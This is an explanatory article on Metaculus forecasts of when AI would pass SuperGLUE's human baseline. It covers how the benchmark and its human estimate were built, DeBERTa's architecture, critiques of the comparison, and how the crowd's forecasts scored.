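# The Metaculus question on when AI would pass the SuperGLUE human baseline

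## SuperGLUE and the question Metaculus asked

In August 2020 the forecasting site Metaculus asked when a language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text, would match or beat the human baseline on SuperGLUE. SuperGLUE is a 2019 benchmark of eight English language-understanding tasks, scored as a single average from 0 to 100. Its human baseline of 89.8 is an estimate based mostly on small samples answered by paid annotators. The median forecast was 11 March 2021, but the question resolved to 30 December 2020, after Microsoft's DeBERTa scored 89.9.

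### From GLUE to SuperGLUE

SuperGLUE succeeded GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a 2018 benchmark that tested models on nine English tasks, all based on existing public datasets, and ranked them on one leaderboard by their average score. Samuel Bowman, a New York University researcher who helped create both benchmarks, described the goal in a 2020 talk, *Evaluating Recent Progress Toward General-Purpose Language Understanding Models*. Researchers wanted one network that could apply a knowledge of English to any new task and would need only enough training data to learn what the possible answers were.

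Progress came from pretraining a network on an enormous body of unlabelled text and then fine-tuning it, which means training it further on labelled examples of one task. The strongest GLUE baseline without pretraining beyond single words scored 63.7. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) gives scores of 66.5 for a system based on the pretrained model ELMo, 72.8 for OpenAI's GPT and 80.2 for Google's BERT. By early July 2019 the best entry stood at 88.4, above the estimated human score of 87.1.

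That human figure came from Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*. They trained crowdworkers on each task, took the majority answer of several workers, and presented the result as a conservative estimate of human performance. They found that humans still outperformed the models of the time, but called the remaining headroom "quite limited".

So GLUE, a little over a year old, was already of little use for ranking the best systems, whose headline scores had almost no room left to improve. But on GLUE's diagnostic set of expert-written inference problems, the models' answers correlated with the right ones at only 0.42, against 0.80 for people. Wang and colleagues did not conclude that machines now understood English as well as people do, and they decided to build a harder test of the same design.

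### The eight tasks and the score

Wang and colleagues put out a public call for tasks and received about 30 proposals. They wanted problems that the best systems of 2019 could not do but that most college-educated English speakers could do without specialist knowledge. The answers also had to be gradable by computer. After discarding proposals with licensing or format problems, they tried the rest on a BERT-based system and human annotators. They then dropped the tasks that people could not do without long training and those that BERT already did well. Eight tasks remained, including the two hardest from GLUE.

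Most of the items look easy to a human reader. In COPA (Choice of Plausible Alternatives), the system reads a premise such as "My body cast a shadow over the grass" and must choose whether the more likely cause is that the sun was rising or that the grass was cut. In Word-in-Context, the system must decide whether a word has the same sense in two sentences or phrases. For example, "board" has different senses in "Room and board" and "He nailed boards across the windows".

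The table lists all eight tasks with the starting scores that Wang and colleagues published. For the three tasks with two metrics each, it gives the average.

| Task | What the system must do | Test items | Best BERT baseline | Human estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Answer a yes/no question about a short passage | 3,245 | 79.0 | 89.0 |
| CommitmentBank | Judge whether a text supports, contradicts or leaves open a claim | 250 | 87.6 | 97.4 |
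| COPA | Pick the likelier cause or effect of an event | 500 | 73.8 | 100.0 |
| MultiRC | Mark each proposed answer to a question about a paragraph as true or false | 1,800 | 47.1 | 66.9 |
| ReCoRD | Restore a name removed from a statement about a news article | 10,000 | 71.7 | 91.5 |
| RTE | Decide whether one sentence follows from another text | 300 | 79.0 | 93.6 |
| Word-in-Context | Decide whether a word has the same sense twice | 1,400 | 69.5 | 80.0 |
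| Winograd Schema Challenge | Work out whether a pronoun refers to a given noun | 146 | 64.3 | 100.0 |
| **Average** | | | **71.5** | **89.8** |

Teams never see the test answers. They download the test items, run their system on them and upload its predictions, which a server scores for the public leaderboard. Wang and colleagues limited each user to two submissions a day and six a month, because a team with unlimited submissions might slowly tune its system to the hidden answers. Teams could otherwise use almost any method or data, and could train a separate model for each task.

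The overall score is a macro-average in which each task counts for one eighth, regardless of how many test items it has. Wang and colleagues weighted the tasks equally because they had no fair way to set unequal weights. One more correct answer therefore raises the overall score by almost 0.09 points on the Winograd task, which has 146 items, but by about 0.001 on ReCoRD, which has 10,000.

At the outset, BERT alone scored 69.0, compared with 47.1 for a system that always gives the most common answer. Wang and colleagues also tested BERT++, which had extra training on related datasets before fine-tuning. It scored 71.5, the best of the baselines but still 18.3 points below the human score. The widest gap was on the Winograd task, where BERT did slightly worse than always giving the most common answer, probably because the task had only 554 training examples.

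Wang and colleagues wrote, "We believe these gaps will be challenging to close." They noted that people scored perfectly on two of the tasks and in the middle or high 90s on three more. They expected real progress to require substantive innovations in several core areas of machine learning, including learning from fewer examples and transferring skill from one task to another. This view was reasonable in 2019, when BERT scored 69, but it was out of date well before anyone put the question to forecasters.

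### How a Metaculus date question works

Metaculus participants state probabilities, the site combines them, and each participant builds a public record of accuracy. Unlike in a betting market, nobody buys or sells anything.

On a "when" question, a forecaster gives a probability distribution over dates. Metaculus explains to newcomers that they do this by dragging a bell curve along a timeline and making it narrower or wider. A forecaster who sees two distinct ways for the event to happen, one soon and one late, can add further curves and weight them. The score depends on the finished curve's height at the date that turns out to be right, so a narrow curve scores well near that date and badly far from it. Forecasters do best by entering the distribution they actually believe.

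The timeline's ends can be open, which lets a forecaster put some probability on dates after the range. The upper end for this question was 21 July 2024, and Metaculus' page for it shows that the crowd put 0.4% of its probability on later dates.

The site computes a community prediction from the individual curves. The Metaculus FAQ describes it as a median of the forecasts that gives recent ones more weight, so that it moves when many people change their minds but hardly moves in response to one unusual forecast. For a date question, the site reports the median date and the quartiles, which are the dates before which the crowd places 25% and 75% of its probability. The site hides the community prediction for a while when a question is new, so that the first few forecasts don't anchor the rest.

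After a question's closing date, nobody can enter or change a forecast. Resolution is a separate step in which the site's administrators settle the answer, and only they can do this. They use the date on which the event met the question's criteria, even if they resolve the question later.

Matthew Barnett, a Metaculus user, wrote the SuperGLUE question, *When will a language model meet or exceed the human baseline on SuperGLUE?* (2020). It opened on 6 August 2020 and closed on 1 November, and only 37 people forecast on it. It resolved to 30 December 2020 at 01:30 UTC, when it was still 29 December in the United States. Forecasting had closed 59 days earlier, so no one could improve the community prediction at the last minute by watching the leaderboard.

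### Half a point to go

By the time the question opened, Google had closed nearly all of the original gap. In October 2019, its researchers presented T5, a model with 11 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*. T5 raised the best SuperGLUE score from 84.6, held by Facebook's RoBERTa, to 88.9, which the paper reasonably describes as nearly matching human performance.

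A later T5 entry did slightly better. *It's Not Just Size That Matters* (Schick and Schütze, 2020) gives the best result as 89.3, half a point below the human baseline.

That entry probably predated the question, though the evidence is indirect. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, still listed the best score as 89.0 in its July 2020 version, two weeks before the question opened. But the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021), an annual survey of the field, includes a chart of record SuperGLUE scores whose dates run from October 2019 to January 2020 and then jump to December 2020. If the chart is complete, T5 reached 89.3 in January 2020 and the OpenAI paper listed an older score. If it is not, the gap to the human baseline may have been 0.8 points when the question opened, instead of 0.5. Either way, the gap was under one point, compared with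 more than 18 for the first BERT baselines.

In the results that Schick and Schütze list, T5 scored above the human estimate on BoolQ, MultiRC and ReCoRD and below it on the other five tasks. Its net shortfall across all eight tasks was about 4.3 points, or about half a point on average. A gain of 4.3 points on any single task would have closed the gap. On the Winograd task, where T5 scored 93.8 and people scored 100, that would have taken six or seven more correct answers out of 146.

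GPT-3, the model that attracted the most attention that summer, scored 71.8, far below the human baseline and about level with the BERT baselines of 2019. OpenAI tested it few-shot, with 32 worked examples of each task in the prompt and no fine-tuning. Its results were very uneven: 92.0 on COPA, second only to T5, but 49.4 on Word-in-Context, about what random guessing would get. In September, with the question still open, Schick and Schütze got 75.4 from a far smaller model by fine-tuning it on 32 examples per task. This was impressive for the model's size but still more than 14 points below the human baseline. Anyone forecasting that AI would pass the baseline within months had to be thinking of models with full fine-tuning.

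Observers at the time could see that models were close to the human baseline. In a 2020 talk, Bowman showed a chart with T5 right beside the human crowdworkers and said that such models now outperformed non-expert humans on nearly all established tests of language understanding. He also doubted that anyone could build another GLUE-style benchmark soon. On 1 October, a month before the question closed, Hogarth and Benaich (2020) wrote in *State of AI Report* that the SuperGLUE human benchmark was "almost surpassed too".

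Barnett was in effect asking how long the last half point would take. This was hard to judge. The previous big step, from RoBERTa to T5, had added more than four points, so a fraction of that gain would be enough. But by the AI Index's dates, nobody had improved the record since January, and T5 had few close competitors. In *DeBERTa*, He, Liu and colleagues later charted a selection of leaderboard scores, in which the best system other than T5 and their own scored 86.7. A team starting from there needed another three points, while Google needed only half a point. Forecasters couldn't know whether Google was still trying.

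## What the human baseline measured and how models passed it

The target in Barnett's question, 89.8, is the average of eight separate estimates of human performance, not the score of any one person who took all of SuperGLUE. The number of people tested, their training and their pay varied from task to task.

### How researchers arrived at 89.8

Wang and colleagues took the human estimates for Word-in-Context, MultiRC, RTE and ReCoRD from earlier papers. For the other four tasks, they hired workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Each worker practised on up to 30 examples and checked the answers, and only those who scored at or above the median could continue. Five workers then answered each item, and the majority's answer counted. Workers answered the whole test set for the Winograd task, but only a random sample of 100 items for BoolQ, CommitmentBank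 and COPA.

*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023), a critique of tests of natural language understanding (NLU), later traced the methods behind the borrowed estimates. The table combines its account with those of the original papers.

| Task | Human score | Who answered | Items | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 89.0 | Five crowdworkers per item | 100 | Majority vote |
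| CommitmentBank | 97.35 (mean of 95.8 and 98.9) | Five crowdworkers per item | 100 | Majority vote |
| COPA | 100.0 | Five crowdworkers per item | 100 | Majority vote |
| Winograd Schema Challenge | 100.0 | Five crowdworkers per item | 146 | Majority vote |
| RTE | 93.6 | Five crowdworkers per item | 500 | Majority vote |
| MultiRC | 66.85 (mean of 81.8 and 51.9) | Four native speakers | Part of the test set | Majority vote |
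| ReCoRD | 91.5 (mean of 91.7 and 91.3) | One crowdworker per item | 10,000 | Single answers |
| Word-in-Context | 80.0 | Four people | 100 each | Average of the four |

The eight scores add up to 718.3. Dividing by eight gives 89.79, which rounds to 89.8.

This average mixes group scores with individual scores. On six tasks, the score comes from a small group's vote. On ReCoRD, it comes from one additional worker's answer to each question, according to *ReCoRD* (2018), the paper that introduced the task. If five workers are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote is right about 99% of the time. Real workers tend to get the same items wrong, so voting helps less in practice, but a perfect score on COPA still doesn't mean that a typical person gets every item right.

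For Word-in-Context, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2018), in *WiC*, gave 100 items to each of four people, who scored 79, 79, 80 and 82, and did not combine their answers by vote. The correct answers depended on whether a dictionary or similar resource listed two uses of a word under the same sense, but the four people never saw those senses. Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados wrote that seeing them would have raised human scores substantially.

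MultiRC has by far the lowest human score, partly because half of that score depends on a very strict metric, exact match. *Looking Beyond the Surface* (Khashabi, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2018) explains that a question can have any number of right answers. Exact match gives credit for a question only if the reader judges every proposed answer correctly. One question on the dataset's website, CogComp's *MultiRC*, is about what children learn from games and has eleven proposed answers, including "to follow rules" and "only learns to follow rules". Someone who judges each answer correctly 95% of the time would get all eleven right only 57% of the time. People scored 51.9 on exact match and 81.8 on the more forgiving metric, F1, which balances wrongly accepted answers against missed ones.

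The RTE estimate comes from the GLUE study by Nangia and Bowman. Their crowdworkers were right 93.6% of the time overall, and 97.4% of the time on items where all five workers agreed. Linguistics PhD students in an earlier study had scored about five points higher than these crowdworkers on a GLUE grammar task. The SuperGLUE baseline therefore describes non-experts with little or no training, and gives little indication of how well a careful expert would do.

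### A margin of one test item

DeBERTa beat the human baseline by 0.1 points, or 0.09 before rounding. People answered 100 COPA items, so one more error would have lowered their COPA score by one point and the overall baseline by 0.125 points, more than DeBERTa's margin. On BoolQ, people got 89 of 100 items right, and one more correct answer would have raised the baseline to 89.91, just above DeBERTa's unrounded 89.88. One more mistake by DeBERTa on the Winograd task would have left it level with the human score.

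DeBERTa's lead over the human baseline, 89.9 to 89.8, is much smaller than the sampling error. For a score of 89 on 100 random items, the standard error (the typical error from random sampling) is about 3.1 points, so BoolQ alone adds about 0.4 points of uncertainty to the overall human average. The two scores are statistically tied, but a tie was enough because Barnett had asked when a model would "meet or exceed" the baseline.

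### Which model crossed first

Pengcheng He and colleagues date the first model to pass the human baseline to 29 December 2020, when a single DeBERTa model scored 89.9 on the leaderboard. Google followed on 5 January 2021 with T5 + Meena, which scored 90.2. On 6 January an ensemble of DeBERTa models, which pools the predictions of several trained copies, led the leaderboard with 90.3. Barnett's question resolved to the first of these dates, allowing for the time difference.

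Many accounts nevertheless put the event in January, mainly because Microsoft did not announce it until 6 January. The announcement gave both DeBERTa scores but not the date the single model passed the baseline. On the same day, Synced's *Microsoft DeBERTa Tops Human Performance on SuperGLUE NLU Benchmark* (2021) credited the model that scored 89.9 as the first to pass the baseline but dated the event to "this week". VentureBeat wrote that two models had passed the baseline "as of early January" and called both the first to do so.

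Windows Central's *Microsoft's neural language AI model surpasses human performance in SuperGLUE test* went further and credited Google with passing the human baseline first. It compared Google's 90.2 from 5 January with the 90.3 that Microsoft's ensemble scored the next day, but left out Microsoft's 89.9 from December. The mistake is easy to make, because the ensemble topped the leaderboard when the news came out.

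The order in which the models passed the baseline hardly matters for judging the forecasts. T5 + Meena cleared it by 0.4 points, so if DeBERTa had fallen just short in December, a model would still have passed only a week later.

### How DeBERTa works

Pengcheng He and colleagues first published DeBERTa in June 2020, two months before Barnett's question opened. A later, larger version passed the baseline with 1.5 billion parameters, about a seventh of T5's 11 billion.

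Like BERT, DeBERTa is a transformer, a network that processes text through layers of "attention". In each layer, the network computes a score for every pair of words, which determines how much the representation of one word draws on the other. BERT starts with a single vector (a list of numbers) for each word, which adds together what the word is and where it stands. DeBERTa keeps content and position in separate vectors. Its attention score for word *i* looking at word *j* is a sum of three terms:

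score(*i*, *j*) = *q*(*i*) · *k*(*j*) + *q*(*i*) · *K*(*i* − *j*) + *k*(*j*) · *Q*(*j* − *i*)

Here *q* and *k* are vectors that the network computes from the words' content, while *K* and *Q* are vectors for the distance between the words. The dot means multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. The first term compares the content of the two words. The second relates the content of word *i* to the distance, and the third does the same for word *j*. The network divides the sum of the terms by √(3*d*), where *d* is the number of entries in each vector, and then turns the scores for word *i* into weights that add up to 1.

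Microsoft gives the example of "deep" and "learning", which depend on each other much more strongly when they are side by side than when they are in different sentences. Separate vectors let the network learn directly how much a given distance matters for a given word.

In pretraining, DeBERTa learns to fill in hidden words, and the distances between words are not always enough to do this. In "a new store opened beside the new mall", both "store" and "mall" follow "new". If both are hidden, knowing where each one is in the sentence helps the model tell the subject from the other noun. DeBERTa therefore also uses absolute positions, adding them just before it predicts the hidden words, whereas BERT adds them at the start.

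The third technique, scale-invariant fine-tuning, makes small changes to the word vectors during fine-tuning and trains the model to give the same answer as before, which makes it less sensitive to irrelevant differences. The size of these vectors varies from word to word, and varies more in large models, which can make this kind of training unstable. The technique therefore puts the vectors on a common scale before changing them.

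He and colleagues removed parts of the new attention and the absolute positions from a small DeBERTa and retrained it to measure what they contributed. On RACE, a set of reading questions from English exams in China, the full model scored 71.7, compared with 66.8 for a RoBERTa they trained themselves. DeBERTa's score fell to 70.3 without the absolute positions, and to between 69 and 70 without either one of the two distance terms. On MNLI, a test of inference, no single removal lowered the score by more than half a point. These gains are useful, but He and colleagues credited the jump past the human baseline to the larger model, which had 48 layers and trained on 160 gigabytes of text, about twice as much as the smaller versions used.

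### DeBERTa and people, task by task

The scores that He and colleagues took from the leaderboard on 6 January show which tasks the models beat the human baseline on. For tasks with two metrics, the table gives the average.

| Task | Human | DeBERTa | DeBERTa minus human | T5 + Meena | DeBERTa ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 89.0 | 90.4 | +1.4 | 91.3 | 90.4 |
| CommitmentBank | 97.35 | 96.05 | −1.3 | 96.7 | 96.65 |
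| COPA | 100.0 | 96.8 | −3.2 | 97.4 | 98.4 |
| MultiRC | 66.85 | 75.95 | +9.1 | 75.65 | 75.95 |
| ReCoRD | 91.5 | 94.3 | +2.8 | 93.85 | 94.3 |
| RTE | 93.6 | 93.2 | −0.4 | 92.7 | 93.2 |
| Word-in-Context | 80.0 | 76.4 | −3.6 | 77.9 | 77.5 |
| Winograd Schema Challenge | 100.0 | 95.9 | −4.1 | 95.9 | 95.9 |
| **Average** | **89.79** | **89.88** | **+0.09** | **90.18** | **90.29** |
| **Average without MultiRC** | **93.06** | **91.86** | **−1.20** | **92.25** | **92.34** |

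People did better than all three entries on five of the eight tasks. DeBERTa trailed the human baseline by a total of 12.6 points on those five and led by a total of 13.3 on the other three, so its average across all eight was about 0.09 points higher.

The older T5 had already beaten people on these same three tasks, and DeBERTa gained little on them. It did slightly worse than T5 on BoolQ. DeBERTa passed the human baseline mostly because it came closer to the perfect human scores on COPA and the Winograd task. It got ten more of the 500 COPA items right than T5 did, and three more of the 146 Winograd items. These 13 answers accounted for most of the last half point, whose timing forecasters were trying to predict.

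MultiRC accounts for more than two-thirds of the points DeBERTa gained on the tasks where it beat people. Without MultiRC, people would lead all three entries by 0.7 to 1.2 points. This alone is a weak reason to dismiss the result, because the overall scores are so close that leaving out a different task can easily help the models. Without the Winograd task, for example, DeBERTa's lead would grow to 0.7 points. But there are independent reasons to distrust the human score on MultiRC.

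### Objections to the comparison

Declerck and colleagues argue that SuperGLUE hindered people and made things easier for models. The most glaring problem, they say, is that people and models answered different sets of items. Models had to answer all 3,245 BoolQ items, while people answered only 100, or 3%. People answered 20% of the items on COPA, 40% on CommitmentBank, and about 17% on RTE. The RTE share is based on Declerck and colleagues' count of 3,000 test items. Wang and colleagues list 300, which must be a misprint, because Nangia and Bowman drew 500 items from that test set.

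A random sample makes the human score less precise, but it is as likely to raise the score as to lower it, so this objection is weaker than it sounds. The comparison is more doubtful for MultiRC. Declerck and colleagues count it as a task where people answered every question, but Wang and colleagues note that the human score covers only a subset of the SuperGLUE test set. According to CogComp's website, SuperGLUE combined two releases of the data, so people may have answered easier or harder questions than the models did.

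Workers' pay varied widely. Wang and colleagues paid an average of $23.75 an hour, and Nangia and Bowman paid $17 for the main task. The ReCoRD workers got $3.60, and the rate for MultiRC is unknown. Declerck and colleagues suggest that low pay may have made people careless on these last two tasks, where DeBERTa had its largest leads. That is plausible, but they did not repeat the test with better-paid workers, and DeBERTa also beat the human baseline on BoolQ, where workers earned the top rate.

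Their best argument is that the official answers contain errors. For one MultiRC question about what changes an object's motion, the answer key counts "Mass of the object" as true and "The object's mass" as false. Another question asks how old an art collector was when he died. The text gives his age as 81, but the key accepts "At the age of 81" and "80 years old" and rejects "81". Careful readers and models both lose points on such items, but a model has trained on thousands of examples from the same source and may have picked up habits of the people who wrote the key.

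Some evidence supports this. When Nangia and Bowman looked only at the GLUE items on which all five workers agreed, which should remove many of the unclear ones, the human lead over BERT grew by more than three points. Declerck and colleagues gave 25 people at a conference in Copenhagen six Word-in-Context items, and most disagreed with the official answer on three. But the researchers had listed those three among the dataset's doubtful items, so the result doesn't show how common such items are. They also searched for errors mainly in tasks with suspiciously low human scores and did not estimate an overall error rate.

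Several features of SuperGLUE favoured people, and Declerck and colleagues give them little weight. Wang and colleagues admitted only the better half of their trainees and combined their answers by vote. They restricted CommitmentBank to items on which the original annotators mostly agreed. They also left out tasks on which models already beat their human baseline. One was PAWS, a test of recognising paraphrases, on which BERT got 91.9% right and the workers 84%. Some of the human lead in 2019 therefore came from the choice of tasks.

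None of these objections changes the answer to Barnett's question. Wang and colleagues had fixed the average and the human estimate in 2019, before any of these models existed, and the question was when a model's average would pass that estimate. Whether DeBERTa understood English as well as people do is a separate matter. Microsoft called the result "an important milestone toward general AI" but said that the model was "by no means" at the human level. People can use what they know from other tasks to solve a new one with few or no examples, whereas DeBERTa needed fine-tuning.

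The dispute is about a measure used in 2020 and has no bearing on what models can do in 2026. Declerck and colleagues find no real evidence that the older models were superhuman, but they add that without a fair test they cannot claim that people were better either.

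## The forecasts compared with what happened

Metaculus ran at least five questions about SuperGLUE, and three have resolved. Forecasters expected too much progress in 2019 and slightly too little in 2020. Their forecast of the top score in June 2021 was almost exactly right. Two others, on few-shot performance, were still open in 2025.

### An 85% forecast that failed

A year before Barnett's question, 74 people forecast on the Metaculus question *By May 2020, will a single language model obtain an average score* (2019), which set the threshold at 90. The question was open from 9 August to 30 December 2019. The crowd's final forecast was an 85% chance of Yes, and the middle half of the forecasts ranged from 78% to 92%. At the deadline on 3 May 2020, the best score was no higher than 89.3, so the question resolved to No. T5 + Meena was the first model to reach 90, on 5 January 2021, about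 eight months after the deadline.

The crowd had good reason to be confident. While the question was open, T5 raised the record from 84.6 to 88.9, leaving 1.1 points to gain in the four months after the question closed. But if the AI Index's dates are right, the record rose to 89.3 in January 2020 and then stayed there for eleven months. That was only 0.7 points short, but a near miss still counts as a failure on a yes/no question. Well-calibrated forecasts of 85% fail about 15% of the time, so one failure is weak evidence of overconfidence.

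The scores that Metaculus publishes for the question look much worse. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the baseline score for a yes/no question compares a forecast with a coin toss:

baseline score = 100 × (log₂ *p* + 1)

Here *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. A forecast of 50% scores 0 and certainty in the right answer scores 100, while a confident mistake can lose far more than 100 points. On this question, someone who gave the wrong outcome a 78% chance would have scored −118, and someone who gave it 92% would have scored −264.

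The crowd scored −125.7. Its final forecast of 85% left 15% for No, and holding that forecast throughout would have scored 100 × (log₂ 0.15 + 1) = −173.7. The actual score was less negative because Metaculus averages the score over the whole time a question is open, in this case 143 days. A constant forecast of 79% would have matched the crowd's score almost exactly, while 70% for half of that time and 85% for the other half would have scored −123.7. Most likely the crowd was less sure at first and became more confident as the record rose.

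The peer score compares a forecaster with the other participants:

peer score = 100 × (ln *p* − ln *G*)

*G* is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the others gave to the actual outcome, which is the *n*th root of the product of the *n* probabilities. The community prediction is usually better than most of the individual forecasts in it, so its peer score is usually positive. Here it was −14.8, so, averaged over time, the crowd gave No about 14% less probability than *G*. Perhaps a minority had strong doubts that barely moved the median. The extra weight on recent forecasts may also have lowered the score, if people became more confident after T5.

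### The date question of 2020

When Barnett's question closed, the crowd's median forecast was 11 March 2021, with quartiles of 26 December 2020 and 28 June 2021. DeBERTa passed the human baseline 71 days before the median but about four days after the lower quartile, so the event fell just inside the middle half of the distribution. If forecasts were perfectly calibrated, about one event in four would still come this early relative to its forecast.

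A simple calculation, which does not come from Metaculus, gives a sense of what the crowd's dates imply. Suppose that after the question closed on 1 November, a high enough score was equally likely to appear on any day, however long people had already waited. The chance that it would appear within *t* days is then

*P*(*t*) = 1 − 2^(−*t*/*m*)

where *m* is the median wait. Setting *m* to the crowd's 130 days gives a chance of about 0.5% a day, or 15% a month. The table compares the resulting forecast with the crowd's.

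| | Crowd | Constant chance |
|---|---|---|
| Days until 25% probability | 55 | 54 |
| Days until 50% probability | 130 | 130 (set to match) |
| Days until 75% probability | 239 | 260 |
| Probability after 21 July 2024 | 0.4% | 0.07% |

The actual wait was 59 days, and *P*(59) is 27%.

The crowd therefore seems to have forecast as if the last half point could come at any time. That would have been sensible in autumn 2020, when the record score had not changed for months and nobody outside the companies knew what they were about to submit.

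But the match is weak evidence of how people reasoned. The median agrees only because the calculation starts from it, and many other curves with a long right-hand tail would give similar quartiles. The crowd's forecast also combines the views of 37 people. Some may have expected a new entry within weeks and others a wait of a year, and the combined curve could look the same even if none of them assumed a constant chance.

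For questions about dates and numbers, Metaculus uses a different formula, since any exact answer has a probability of zero:

baseline score = 100 × (ln *f* − ln *b*) / 2

*f* is the height of the forecaster's curve at the correct date, and *b* is the height of a flat curve, which treats all dates in the range as equally likely. The crowd scored 90.9, so *f* was about 6.2 times *b* on average over the 87 days the question was open. Its peer score was 46.6. Metaculus halves peer scores on such questions too, so the crowd's curve was about 2.5 times as high at the correct date as the geometric mean of the other participants' curves.

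These are strong results, given that the average baseline score on such questions was 13 as of November 2023 and the highest possible score was 183. The crowd scored well despite missing by 71 days, partly because its forecast was compared with a flat curve over several years, ending in July 2024, which is easy to beat. A forecaster who had confidently picked a week in March would have had a median no further from the actual date but would have scored far worse.

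### The top score in June 2021

In December 2020, as part of a tournament on AI progress, Metaculus opened a question about the record SuperGLUE score, and 71 forecasters answered it. Metaculus' *What will the state-of-the-art performance on SuperGLUE be* (2020) gives a community median of 90.46, with quartiles of 90.3 and 90.79. The actual score was 90.4.

This was a much easier question than the other two. It opened two weeks before DeBERTa passed the human baseline but did not close until 13 February 2021, when the DeBERTa ensemble had held the record at 90.3 for more than five weeks. A record can only rise, so by then forecasters only had to predict how much it would rise in the next four months. Their median implied a gain of 0.16 points, and the actual gain was 0.1. The final forecast was accurate, but it doesn't show that anyone had foreseen the jump from 89.3 to 90.3.

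Besides the community median, Metaculus computes a separate aggregate forecast by an undisclosed method. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) mainly analysed this aggregate. At closing, its median for this question was 90.40, which matched the result exactly.

The crowd's final median was almost exactly right, but its baseline score of 60.6 and peer score of 33.3 were both lower than on the date question. This is probably partly because the scores are averaged over the time the question was open. For the first 23 of its 61 days, nobody had yet seen a score of 90.3, and a forecaster who expected only a small gain over 89.3 would have given 90.4 a low probability. The two questions also had different ranges, which changes how hard it is to score better than a flat probability distribution. Metaculus cautions that scores on single questions are not very informative.

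### Two few-shot questions without an answer

The remaining forecasts were about models that see only a handful of examples in the prompt. Forty-seven people answered Metaculus' *When will AI achieve superhuman few-shot performance on SuperGLUE?* Their median was 30 June 2023, with quartiles of 23 June 2022 and 6 March 2025, and they put a 4.4% probability on dates after August 2030. Thirty-two people answered a companion question, *How many parameters (in billions) is needed to achieve superhuman few-shot performance* (2020). Their median was 107 billion, with quartiles of about 25 billion and 627 billion.

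The size forecast was bold. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and scored 71.8, 18 points below the human baseline, yet the crowd thought that a smaller model would more likely than not be enough. Reaching the baseline by scaling up GPT-3 would have been very expensive. Schick and Schütze list the scores of eight versions of GPT-3 on practice items, which rise from 50.1 at 125 million parameters to 73.2 at 175 billion, or about 2.2 points for each doubling in size. At that rate, a model would need roughly 30 trillion parameters to reach 89.8, so the crowd must have been counting on better methods.

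Metaculus still listed the date question as unresolved in January 2025 and the size question as unresolved in July 2025. Forecasting on the size question closed at the end of 2021, but its scheduled resolution date is 31 December 2029. Nobody can properly score either forecast until Metaculus resolves the questions.

It is unclear what counts as few-shot. OpenAI showed GPT-3 32 examples per task without training it on them, while Schick and Schütze trained on theirs. They rewrote each item as a fill-in-the-blank sentence in several ways and fine-tuned a set of models on each wording. These models then labelled up to 20,000 more examples, which were used to train a final model. It had 223 million parameters, 785 times fewer than GPT-3, and the best version scored 3.6 points higher than GPT-3. If this method counts as few-shot, the number of parameters needed could be far lower.

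Even when a model isn't trained on the examples, its score depends on how many are in the prompt. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports that GPT-3 kept improving up to 32 examples per task, about the most that would reliably fit. *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners* (2024) reports that a version of DeBERTa, given the same kind of test, scored lower with eight or more examples, probably because it handled long prompts badly. The paper's main results use the number of examples that worked best for each task. This is a reasonable way to show what a model can do, but it is more generous than the fixed number OpenAI used.

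A more serious problem is that later models may have trained on SuperGLUE itself. The developers of GLM-130B, a Chinese and English model with 130 billion parameters, included the training sets of seven of the eight tasks in its training data. *GLM-130B* (2022) describes the model's SuperGLUE results as neither few-shot nor fine-tuned and warns against comparing them with those of other models. *NLP Evaluation in trouble* (2023) argues that developers cannot fully avoid such contamination when they gather huge amounts of text from the internet, and that outside researchers need access to the data to check for it. SuperGLUE's training examples have been public since 2019, so a high score from a recent model with secret training data would not prove that it had learned the tasks from its prompt.

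Developers also had less reason to run the test. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives few-shot results for academic exam questions, common-sense reasoning and school mathematics, but none for SuperGLUE as a whole. The size question is also harder to resolve because companies often keep parameter counts secret. *TurtleBench* (2024), a test of models on yes/no puzzles, lists the sizes of both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as "undisclosed". If a model like these beat the human baseline, that might answer the date question but not the size question.

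Errors in SuperGLUE's answer keys also make the target harder to reach, because a few-shot model sees too few examples to learn the patterns in them. Such a model could understand the text better than DeBERTa did and still score lower. So the lack of an official answer isn't evidence that current models would fail.

Metaculus may never resolve either question to a date or a number. It has resolved other questions as "ambiguous", including *If tested, would GPT-3 demonstrate text-based intelligence parity with human 4th graders?*, which was about a test that someone would first have had to run.

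### Were the forecasters too slow?

Prieto concluded that forecasters generally underestimated progress on benchmarks in the tournament that included the June 2021 question. This conclusion appears in a version of the analysis published by Open Philanthropy, the foundation that commissioned the forecasts. The three settled SuperGLUE forecasts don't follow this pattern. The crowd's 2019 forecast was at least eight months too early, and its 2020 forecast was about ten weeks too late. Its final median for June 2021 was too high by less than a tenth of a point.

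Forecasters may have missed both times because they relied too much on the recent pace of progress. In 2019, the record had just climbed several points within months, and they expected the climb to continue. By the autumn of 2020, the record had hardly moved since January, and they expected a gain to take four more months when it took two. This explanation is a guess, because forecasters' reasons can't be inferred from the numbers alone, and a 27th-percentile outcome needs no special explanation.

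The three questions are not independent tests of the crowd's judgement. The first two set almost the same target, 90 and 89.8, and models reached both within a week of each other. Forecasters on the third question could see the jump before submitting their final forecasts. Metaculus's largest error on SuperGLUE was to expect too much of AI, even though its forecast on the date question was too cautious.

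## How fast SuperGLUE saturated and what that taught forecasters

DeBERTa passed the human baseline about 20 months after Wang and colleagues released SuperGLUE in May 2019. Passing the human baseline is different from saturation. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the best models and those models are close to the highest score that seems achievable. The definition leaves out human scores, partly because researchers often lack a human baseline or measure it inconsistently. Models that have all passed the human baseline can also still have very different scores.

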